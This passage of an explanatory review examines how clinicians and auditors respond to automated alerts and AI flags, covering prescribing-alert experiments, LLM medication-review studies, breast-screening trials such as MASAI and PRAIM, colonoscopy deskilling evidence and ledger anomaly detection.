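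| Type of case | Missed the error: no alerts | Missed the error: correct alert | Missed the error: wrong alert | Withheld the safe medicine: no alerts | Withheld the safe medicine: wrong alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three medicines | 46% | 8% | 79% | 3% | 69% |
| Three medicines, with an interruption | 55% | 8% | 79% | 6% | 59% |
| Eight medicines | 48% | 9% | 75% | 13% | 64% |

Both forms of overreliance appeared in every type of case. Lyell and colleagues had expected longer lists and interruptions to increase overreliance, but neither had a clear effect. The longer lists may not have made the task hard enough to test this, since students without alerts missed about half the errors whether the list was long or short.

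The students followed correct alerts much more often than false ones, so they were not simply obeying. Many who overrode a false alert had looked up the medicine and found no such problem. Some who overrode a correct alert wrote that the dose was the patient's usual one, which resembles a common reason for overrides in real hospitals. Students also gave that kind of reason for overriding false alerts, so it is a poor guide to whether an override was right.

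The design may exaggerate how often people miss unflagged errors. Every case contained exactly one planted error, and students could have noticed this after a few cases. They might then have mistaken a false alert for that error and stopped looking. A fourth group of cases, with an error but no alert, would have shown how many errors students miss without alerts.

The participants were also inexperienced. Their average age was 24, and only 6% reported any training in electronic prescribing. The researchers had told them that the alerts were highly accurate, whereas working doctors know from experience that most are not. Doctors are therefore probably less likely to accept a false alert. But a doctor who overrides nearly every alert may still assume that the system would give a warning about a dangerous allergy. Prescribers interviewed for *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional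 prescribers* raised the possibility of over-reliance. Lyell and colleagues leave the question of how often over-reliance occurs in everyday prescribing to later research.

### Changing which alerts appear, and how

Alerts change what doctors prescribe, but it is unclear how much this protects patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, reviewed eight studies, seven of them randomised trials, with 43,413 patients. Interaction alerts modestly changed prescribing but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted. The odds ratio was 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34), so the data are compatible with anything from a 44% fall in the odds of harm to a 34% rise.

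*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* is more positive. It finds moderately strong evidence that decision support systems reduce medication errors and weaker evidence that they prevent harm. But some of the included studies compare electronic prescribing with paper, so some of the benefit may come from legible, complete orders rather than from alerts.

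More selective alerts can get a better response. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts that appear only for patients whose genetic test shows they break down certain painkillers slowly. Prescribers accepted 1,479 of 2,361 of these alerts (63%), and the rate was 60% in both 2020 and 2024. They accepted only 40% when the patient had taken this type of painkiller before, compared with 96% when the patient had not. These rates don't show whether previous use was good evidence that the patient tolerated the medicine or whether prescribers were just reluctant to change an established treatment.

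Hospitals can also remove alerts that the patient's record contradicts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* identifies false allergy alerts using evidence that a patient has tolerated a medicine. The US agency's review describes two studies in which hospitals reduced or eliminated allergy alerts for penicillin and related antibiotics without a significant increase in allergic reactions. Serious reactions are uncommon, so a small increase would be hard to detect.

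A more forceful option is a hard stop, which prevents the prescriber from clicking past the alert. The US agency's review cites evidence that hard stops work better than alerts requiring only acknowledgement for interactions involving medicines that prevent blood clots. Early experience at Penda's clinics, where over a third of visits ended with an unresolved red flag, also suggests that acknowledgement alone achieves little. But a hard stop makes false flags more harmful, because it can delay a medicine the patient needs. Hard stops are therefore best suited to alerts that are almost always right and concern serious harm.

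Some hospitals have tried software that learns how each prescriber responds to alerts and hides some of them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that single-site studies have shown this is feasible. But such software may learn to hide correct alerts that a doctor has been wrongly ignoring. The override rate would then fall, and the system would appear to have improved. Training the software on expert judgements of which alerts were relevant would be safer.

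Software can also learn what doctors usually prescribe for similar patients and flag unusual orders. This could catch slips that no written rule covers, such as selecting the wrong medicine from a menu. But it would flag treatment that is unusual for a good reason, and it would tend to miss mistakes that many doctors make.

### Language models that check prescriptions

A language model can read the diagnosis and clinical notes as well as the list of medicines, so it might avoid many irrelevant alerts. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) found that language models working alone consistently outperformed pharmacists at prescription review. But *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a model on the records of 277 patients in England and found that most of the model's failures came from misjudging context rather than from gaps in its knowledge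 of medicines. For example, it applied standard guidelines without adjusting them for the individual patient, and prescribers have long made a similar complaint about rule-based alerts.

In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) had six pharmacists from two hospitals review invented but realistic cases, some with comments from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and some without. The full set of 40 cases contained 91 errors. The pharmacists correctly identified 46% of errors unaided and 61% with the model, but the differences between the pharmacists alone, the model alone and the two together were not statistically significant. For dosing errors, the share identified fell from 52% to 43% with the model. Inaccurate advice may have misled the pharmacists, or the decline may be due to chance because the study was so small.

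The study doesn't report separately on errors that the model missed, but its averages allow a rough estimate. The model found 51% of errors by itself. If the pharmacists kept all of these, they must have found about a fifth of the remaining errors to reach 61%. If they rejected some of the model's correct flags, they found more than a fifth. Today's models are far more capable, so they should leave fewer errors for the pharmacist to find.

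Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, report a much larger improvement. Two junior pharmacists at a Shanghai hospital retrospectively checked 213 real prescriptions. One reviewed each prescription unaided and the other reviewed it with flags from a small open model that had access to the medicines' official leaflets. Senior pharmacists had judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate.

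| | Pharmacist alone | Model alone | Pharmacist with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate prescriptions caught | 34 of 62 | 62 of 62 | 61 of 62 |
| Sound prescriptions wrongly rejected | 9 of 151 | 15 of 151 | 5 of 151 |
| Overall accuracy | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.2% |
| Average time per prescription | 2.3 minutes | – | 1.1 minutes |

The pharmacists dismissed 10 of the model's 15 false flags but also overrode one correct flag. In this case, the pharmacists and the model together clearly did better than either alone. However, 51 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions had a medicine that did not suit the recorded diagnosis, and none had a dangerous interaction. Errors were also common, and Liu and colleagues calculate that the model's precision would fall from about 80% to 35% if only 5% of prescriptions were inappropriate.

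The trial couldn't measure how well pharmacists find unflagged errors, because the model flagged every inappropriate prescription. All five wrong rejections in the assisted reviews came from the model's false flags, so the pharmacists did not reject any of the 136 prescriptions that it left unflagged. Those decisions were all correct, but the pharmacists would have made the same ones if they had barely looked at the prescriptions. The halved review time doesn't settle how carefully they checked, because looking up the leaflets automatically also saves time. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may check unflagged prescriptions too lightly, and recommend regular audits of them. They could test for this by withholding a few correct flags.

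A trial of a different kind of AI did measure missed errors among professionals. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 licensed pharmacists to compare a photograph of the pills in a bottle with a picture of the correct medicine. Unaided, they rejected 81% of wrongly filled bottles. When the AI wrongly approved a bottle, they rejected it 77% of the time if they saw only its verdict on features such as colour and shape, and 83% if they also saw how certain it was. These results suggest much less overreliance than among the medical students, but each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, and the difference between 77% and 83% is two decisions out of 30.

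The evidence on false flags is stronger, because each pharmacist saw 16 of them. Without the AI, the pharmacists wrongly rejected 5% of correctly filled bottles. When the AI wrongly recommended rejection, the rate rose to 19% with the plain verdict and 14% with the measure of certainty.

Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*, showed the AI's advice only after a pharmacist had made a decision, and only if the AI disagreed. This should keep the advice from influencing the pharmacist's initial check. Trust fell most when the AI wrongly challenged a correct decision, and the drop was about 2 points larger on a 100-point scale than when the advice was visible from the start. The paper reports effects on trust, not how many wrongly filled bottles the 50 pharmacists caught.

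## Breast screening and colonoscopy: lesions the software marks and lesions it misses

German breast-screening clinics have used a late warning, like the one Kim and colleagues tested on pharmacists, in more than 200,000 examinations. Screening is one of the few fields where people can later count many of the errors that both the software and the reviewers missed.

In European programmes, two radiologists usually read each woman's mammogram (a breast X-ray) independently. If either sees something suspicious, they typically discuss it with colleagues, and the clinic may recall the woman for further tests, including a biopsy. About 6 in 1,000 women screened turn out to have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time looking at healthy breasts.

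### When the radiologist sees the software's result

The oldest kind of software puts marks on the image while the radiologist reads it. The marks point to places the radiologist might have skipped, but they may also draw attention away from the rest of the image.

Newer software can score a whole examination before anyone reads it. A clinic can use the score for triage, which means deciding how many radiologists should read the images or grouping together the examinations that look normal. Triage saves work, but a radiologist who knows that the software found nothing may look less carefully.

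Other software shows a warning only after the radiologist has called the images normal, and only if it rates them as highly suspicious. This avoids many needless flags on images where the radiologist has already noticed a problem. The warning can't bias the first look at those images, but a radiologist who expects to be warned about mistakes may search less carefully from the start. Late warnings can add recalls but can't prevent unnecessary ones, because they appear only when the radiologist wasn't going to recall the patient.

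### Early computer-aided detection

US regulators approved the first computer-aided detection software for mammograms in 1998, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of American mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

Early tests gave some reason for this enthusiasm. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women with and without the software. All the women had been cleared at screening, but 31 of them developed cancer before their next appointment. The radiologists identified the cancer in 32% of readings without the software and 42% with it. With the software, they also recalled more of the healthy women, 24% instead of 17%.

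That is about two additional false recalls for each additional cancer, in a test where a quarter of the women had cancer. If the software had the same effects in ordinary screening, then for every 1,000 women screened, radiologists would find about 0.6 more cancers and recall about 70 more healthy women, which is more than 100 false recalls for each additional cancer. The true ratio would differ because the test used only cancers that radiologists had already missed once.

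Results from American clinics were disappointing. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a study by Fenton and colleagues, covering 1998 to 2002, which found radiologists were less accurate overall with the software. A study published in 2011 found that the software increased recalls without increasing the share of cancers found. Neither study was a randomised trial, so the clinics that bought the software may have differed from the others. But the results are what we would expect if radiologists followed some false marks and learned to dismiss many of the correct ones. In the early test, the software put an average of 2.8 marks on each woman's images and marked the images of 82% of the healthy women.

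### Cancers the software doesn't mark

Cancers that the software fails to mark may be another reason for the poor results. *The message matters* summarises experiments in which people missed more of these cancers with the software than without it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, including a study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. The readers examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. Of the cancers the AI missed, they detected a median of 71% without the marks and 39% with them.

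The comparison covers the same cancers both times, so the drop isn't just a sign that the AI missed the harder ones. In the formula for when a critic helps, *u* was about 0.39, a loss of 32 percentage points. Write *g* for the gain in detection on cancers the software does mark. Readers then find more cancers overall only if

*r·g > (1 − r)·0.32*

If the software marks 90% of cancers, a gain of 4 points on those is enough, but if it marks only half, as in the early test, the gain has to exceed 32 points.

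The loss in a real clinic could be quite different. Ten readers is a small sample, and the researchers deliberately included unusually many AI errors. Readers who noticed these errors may have trusted the software less than they would at work, but they may also have been less careful because no patients were at risk.

Dratsch and colleagues tested what happens when the AI gives a wrong answer rather than missing something. Sánchez reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the images look. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

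| Radiologists | Correct rating with right suggestion | Correct rating with wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference to radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The experiment had no unaided readings, so part of the difference in accuracy after right and wrong suggestions may come from the help of right ones rather than the harm of wrong ones. A wrong rating doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

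A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. With only three readers at each level of experience, this is weak evidence that experts can ignore false marks.

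Warnings about the software's mistakes may help if they are strong enough. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) reports experiments in which telling participants about the software's drawbacks made no difference at first, but a stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced overreliance, including when cancers were rarer. By contrast, telling the medical students in the prescribing experiment to always check did not prevent overreliance.

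### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University, which ran the trial.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which concern interval cancers. It defines these as cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Sánchez gives the main figures.

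| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers than standard screening, with 44% less reading work. The rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, was 0.88 times the rate under standard screening (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. By the trial's own standard, this showed that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse. Showing that the drop from 1.76 to 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women was real would take nearly 600,000 women in each group.

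Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, so most of the additional ones would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and treating those would have been unnecessary. Sensitivity rises in both cases, and would still have been about 78% with AI if interval cancers had not fallen.

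### Separating the flags from the triage

MASAI introduced risk scores, marks and single reading together. Taking away a second reader is unlikely to increase the number of cancers found, so the marks or scores probably helped. Radiologists with fewer images to read may also have given each one more attention. The trial can't separate these effects, but a four-group trial could, by testing single and double reading, each with the marks shown and with them hidden.

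*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but only 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of those interval cancers would have had only one reader. The software did much worse on the cancers that people had missed, where a critic could help most.

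Other studies kept both readers and added AI flags. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023), the AI acted as an additional reader and could send cases for further review after standard double reading. This found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar arrangement in the ScreenTrustCAD study, where radiologists couldn't see the AI's results while reading. Examinations the AI scored above a set threshold went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them, and this triple reading did better than conventional double reading.

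These designs are better evidence for flags than MASAI is, because they leave the original readings in place. They also protect *u*, since radiologists don't know which images the AI has not flagged. However, they save no reading time and add cases to discuss.

### PRAIM's late warning

The German PRAIM study combined triage with a late warning. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every examination, and each could use ordinary viewing software or an AI viewer made by Vara, some of whose staff took part in the study. The researchers counted an examination in the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists had used the AI viewer.

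The viewer tagged just over half of examinations as normal before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist called one of these examinations normal, the viewer marked the suspicious area and displayed a warning with a prompt to reconsider.

| Safety net in the AI group | Number | Share of previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 260,739 | – |
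| Software found the images highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Radiologist saw the warning | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted it | 1,077 | 48% |
| Clinic recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Doctors found cancer | 204 | 38% |

Radiologists saw a warning in fewer than 1 in 100 examinations, so alert fatigue should be much less of a problem than with prescribing alerts. Only about 9% of the warnings led to a cancer diagnosis, but a second look at an image takes little time and a missed cancer can be fatal. Doctors found cancer in 38% of the women recalled after a warning, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group.

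Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. This may be overstated, because a second radiologist also read each examination and might have raised the same concern. In 59% of the AI group, only one of the two readers used the AI viewer.

The other 1,692 warnings didn't lead to a recall, either because the radiologist rejected them or because colleagues later decided the images were harmless. If 2% of the women in these cases had cancer, the clinics acted on about 86% of the correct warnings, but if 10% did, they acted on only 55%. Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine the rejected warnings after two to three years of follow-up.

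The study found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The AI group also had slightly fewer recalls. The 204 cancers found after warnings were about 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the safety net could account for most of the increase. More than half of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are confined to the milk ducts and may never become dangerous.

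These rates depend heavily on a statistical adjustment, before which they were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to other software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. This left more of the cancers in the control group, which the researchers had not expected, and they had to change their analysis. Their adjustment for the tag and for the pair of radiologists seems reasonable, and the results held up under several checks, but a randomised trial wouldn't have needed it.

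### Cancers in examinations tagged normal

We can also use PRAIM's published figures to roughly test whether the normal tag made radiologists less careful. The software assessed the control group's images too, so we can compare the cancers it missed in each group.

| Examinations the software considered normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent for group discussion | 5.2% | 5.1% |
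| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 examinations | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 of these cancers. At the control group's rate, they would have found 36, so the tags may have led them to overlook 16. They spent a median of 16 seconds reading examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds reading those with no tag or warning.

There are good reasons to doubt this explanation. With so few cancers, the difference could just about be due to chance. The AI group also recalled slightly more of these women, which is not what we would expect if radiologists had cleared the images with little scrutiny. Some radiologists may have noticed something suspicious in the AI viewer and switched to the other software to examine it, which could have moved a cancer into the control group. Radiologists in the control group could also sometimes see the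 tags, because the tags appeared in the list of examinations to be read.

Even if the tags caused the whole shortfall, they would account for 16 missed cancers, far fewer than the 204 found after warnings. The balance could change if radiologists came to trust the tags more. Eisemann and colleagues note that their data come from an early period when radiologists were still learning to use the software. A follow-up comparison of interval cancers among women with normal tags in the two groups could settle whether the tags caused radiologists to miss cancers.

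### Colonoscopy and the loss of unaided skill

Using a critic could also affect how people work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software marks possible growths on the live video. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

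*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Gains in routine use can be smaller. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* reports a rate of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without it across 17,604 examinations, and found that AI did not increase detection of advanced adenomas.

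Most marks don't lead to anything useful. In *Clinical consequences of computer-aided colorectal polyp detection*, endoscopists worked without seeing the AI's marks while a second observer watched for them. When the AI had detected something, the endoscopist looked again. According to EndoQ's *Clinical Impact of AI-Assisted Polyp Detection Published in Gut*, endoscopists found 86 additional polyps this way in 946 patients, only one of them an advanced adenoma, and the recommended follow-up changed for 22 patients. The software produced 26,541 false marks, more than 300 for each additional polyp, including marks that appeared only for a moment.

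Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (795 colonoscopies) to 22.4% (648 colonoscopies). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

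If the AI caused this, the effect is large, but the before-and-after design leaves other explanations possible. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that tiredness or lack of time could explain the lower rate. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months. A change in habits seems more plausible.

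The detection rate was also below the original 28.4% on days when the software was on, at 25.3%, which adds to the doubt. Overreliance could lower detection both with and without the software, but so could busier clinics or patients with fewer adenomas. The clinics with the highest rates before AI had the largest falls, which can happen by chance if those rates were unusually high. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

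In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that endoscopists may have shifted their attention to parts of the job that the software doesn't do. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate measures of performance with and without it. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

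Two other studies found no such decline.

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided examinations compared | Before AI and during its use on other days | Before AI and after its removal | Over three years while other rooms had AI |
| Number of unaided examinations | 1,443 | 3,274 | 2,356 |
| Measure | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one adenoma |
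| Result | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 29.7% before, 30.0% after | No decline |

The Norwegian study is *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Six experienced and seven less experienced endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. AI raised the less experienced group's detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5% but didn't help the experienced group. Neither group did significantly better or worse in the second period without AI than in the first.

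In the Norwegian study, the odds ratio between the first and last periods was 0.93 for experienced endoscopists (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes the Polish figure of 0.69, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in this group. But the Norwegian study didn't count polyps under 5 mm, and a decline might appear first in the detection of those polyps. The less experienced endoscopists were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

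Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary, because it occurred while the endoscopists were still using AI on other days. That explanation fits less well with the Japanese results in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), which studied a hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms and found no decline in unaided detection. Endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve. But the study covered a single centre, and three years of ordinary learning could have masked some harm. So far there is little evidence that using AI causes a lasting loss of skill, though it may temporarily change endoscopists' habits.

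Even a temporary change would distort trials. In the Polish clinics, AI appears to add 2.9 percentage points to the detection rate when we compare examinations with and without it in the same months, but even the assisted rate is 3.1 points lower than the rate before AI. Wang and Baiocchi warned of this problem in trials where the same people work both with and without the software. Comparing whole hospitals largely avoids it. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports that a comparison of US veterans' facilities with and without AI still found a benefit.

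### Why screening is easier to measure

A biopsy usually shows within weeks whether a flag the clinic acted on was correct. Many of the cancers radiologists miss are found later, either between screenings (interval cancers) or at the next screening. Researchers can therefore estimate all four terms of the formula, including *u*, if they also record what the software flagged.

Benefits agencies have no equivalent of an interval cancer (one diagnosed between screenings) to reveal wrongful denials that nobody appeals, and the results of appeals are an unreliable guide to those denials. A mistake in a company's accounts can also stay hidden for years, and auditors have no test like a biopsy to settle whether a suspicious entry is wrong.

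A biopsy can confirm that a woman has cancer, but it can't show whether the cancer would ever have harmed her. Some interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) weren't visible at the time of screening, so not all of them represent mistakes. Measured accuracy also depends on the length of follow-up. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed women in the NHS for 39 months and found that the first radiologist had caught 44% of cancers, compared with 54% for Google's AI. Both figures would have been higher if the researchers had counted only cancers diagnosed within a few months.

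Evidence about missed lesions is weaker in colonoscopy because bowel cancers usually take years to develop. A conference study reported by HMP Global Learning Network found that 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer 6 to 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. The drop would be a major benefit if AI caused it, but equipment, training and patients may also have changed. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces cancer or deaths.

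Because researchers have to wait for outcomes, their results also often apply to old software. Vara updated its viewer ten times during PRAIM and changed the AI models three times. A newer version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 93.5% of the Norwegian cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%.

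## Financial and tax auditing: anomaly flags and auditors' judgement

A company's external auditors give an opinion on whether its accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud large enough to mislead people who rely on the accounts. Such misstatements are rare, as cancers are in breast screening, but auditing has no equivalent of a later cancer diagnosis to reliably reveal what was missed. Most experiments therefore measure how auditors respond to software, not whether the accounts become more accurate.

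### Scoring every entry in the ledger

A company's general ledger records each transaction as an entry with a date, an amount and the accounts it affects. Auditors traditionally examined a few hundred entries out of perhaps millions, so they could easily miss rare errors, as Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding*. People who know what auditors test can also avoid it. An article in the Journal of Accountancy describes a fraud in which managers worked out each quarter how far earnings had fallen short, then filled the gap with fictitious entries. They made about half a million of these a year, all below $5,000, the amount at which the auditors started testing.

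Software can score every entry instead. The simplest kind applies rules that auditors write, such as flagging entries made at the weekend. Other software looks for outliers, entries that differ from the usual pattern. If a company has records of past errors, a model can learn from them and estimate the probability that a new entry is wrong. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, has a tool that scans millions of entries for anomalies, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025). Auditors then decide which entries to investigate. MindBridge (2022), which sells such software, suggests options such as testing the highest-scoring entries, testing everything rated high risk, or sampling from groups of entries.

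Software that scores every entry could still miss the half-million fictitious ones, because each might look ordinary. In the article's simulation, the fraud could have been detected by a test based on Benford's law, the tendency of numbers in many kinds of data to start with low digits more often than high ones. Such a test flags a suspicious pattern across many entries, so auditors would still have to work out which ones were fake.

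The bigger practical problem is the number of false flags. In an invented example, 20 of a ledger's 1 million entries are seriously wrong. Even software that flags 90% of these and only 1% of the correct entries raises 18 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. At 10 minutes per flag, a team with 100 hours can check only 600 flags.

| Invented example, 1 million entries | Entries to check | Serious errors among them | Hours to check them all | Errors found in 100 hours |
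|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 600 | 0.01 on average | 100 | 0.01 on average |
| Software flags 90% of errors and 1% of correct entries | 10,018 | 18 | 1,670 | About 1 |
| Software flags 50% of errors and 0.05% of correct entries | 510 | 10 | 85 | 10 |

The last column assumes that auditors recognise every error they check, and that they pick flags at random when there are too many to check. Even with 10,000 false flags, an hour of checking finds about 90 times as many errors as it would with a random sample, but the team finds only 1 of the 20. It does much better with a higher threshold, although the software then fails to flag half of the errors.

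Svanberg and colleagues report that an overload of flags has led organisations to go back to sampling or switch the software off. They recommend letting auditors control the number of flags by moving the threshold. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), is more cautious about such changes. The FRC's *Addressing Exceptions in the use of Audit Data Analytics* gives the example of a tool that flags any sale not matched by a cash payment or a customer's debt. If customers often pay by gift card, the tool will flag a lot of normal sales, and the auditor can reasonably set it to accept gift cards too. But the FRC warns auditors not to change the settings just to reduce their work. It says they should revise the audit plan if they don't have time to deal with the flags.

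The two recommendations are for different kinds of auditor. Svanberg and colleagues write about internal auditors, who check their own organisation's records and can decide how much checking is worthwhile. External auditors have to collect enough evidence to support a public opinion, and a threshold that suits their timetable may leave them with too little.

Software that learns from past errors can learn only from those that people have found. Svanberg and colleagues tested such a model at the agency that administers Swedish government employees' pensions. Of the 131,039 people in the data, 6,538 (5%) had a record that someone later corrected because of a mistake about when a job ended. The researchers treated these corrections as the known errors, but believed they were only a fraction of the real ones. If the model flags a real error that nobody has noticed, the flag counts as false, so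 measured precision is too low. Measured recall may be too high, because it covers only the kinds of errors that people manage to find. Fraud is even harder to model because it is usually too rare to train on; Svanberg and colleagues put it at under 0.01% of transactions.

### Whether auditors follow up flags

The table's assumption that auditors recognise every flagged error is optimistic. In *Inheriting vs. Developing Audit Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues gave auditors a scenario in which a data test showed that a company's sales looked normal except for one section, a possible sign of fraud. Some were told they had developed the test themselves, and others that they had inherited it from a colleague. NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) reports that, among the 173 participants,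 54% of those told they had developed the test said more work was needed and took the matter to their boss or the company's management, compared with 26% of those told they had inherited it.

This is a serious problem for AI critics because nearly all of their users will have inherited them. If auditors followed up only 26% of the correct flags in the last row of the table, they would find 2 or 3 of the 20 errors instead of 10.

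A third group inherited the test with a memo explaining how a colleague had developed it, and 34% of them followed up. Li and colleagues conclude that such memos help. But if the groups were about the same size, the improvement from 26% to 34% is about five people, which on its own could easily be chance. The gap between 26% and 54% is much harder to explain by chance.

False flags make auditors less responsive, as they seem to do with drug alerts. *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions* (Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues, 2020) found that practising auditors showed less professional scepticism in response to a tool's red flags when it produced more false ones. Consistently rewarding scepticism helped, but only when false flags were less common, so a firm can't rely on incentives to make up for a tool's poor precision.

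Occasional rewards may even do harm. NC State (2021) describes experiments in which professional auditors became less likely to pursue the next red flag after being rewarded for costly follow-up work, while graduate students became more likely to do so. Brazel, who worked on all three studies, thinks the professionals had learned not to expect praise for such work, so when they got some, they stopped rather than risk losing what they had gained.

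### When auditors discount AI advice

AI can also challenge a company's estimates, such as how much a bank should set aside for loans that may go bad. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) tested whether auditors take such challenges less seriously from AI than from a person, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion.

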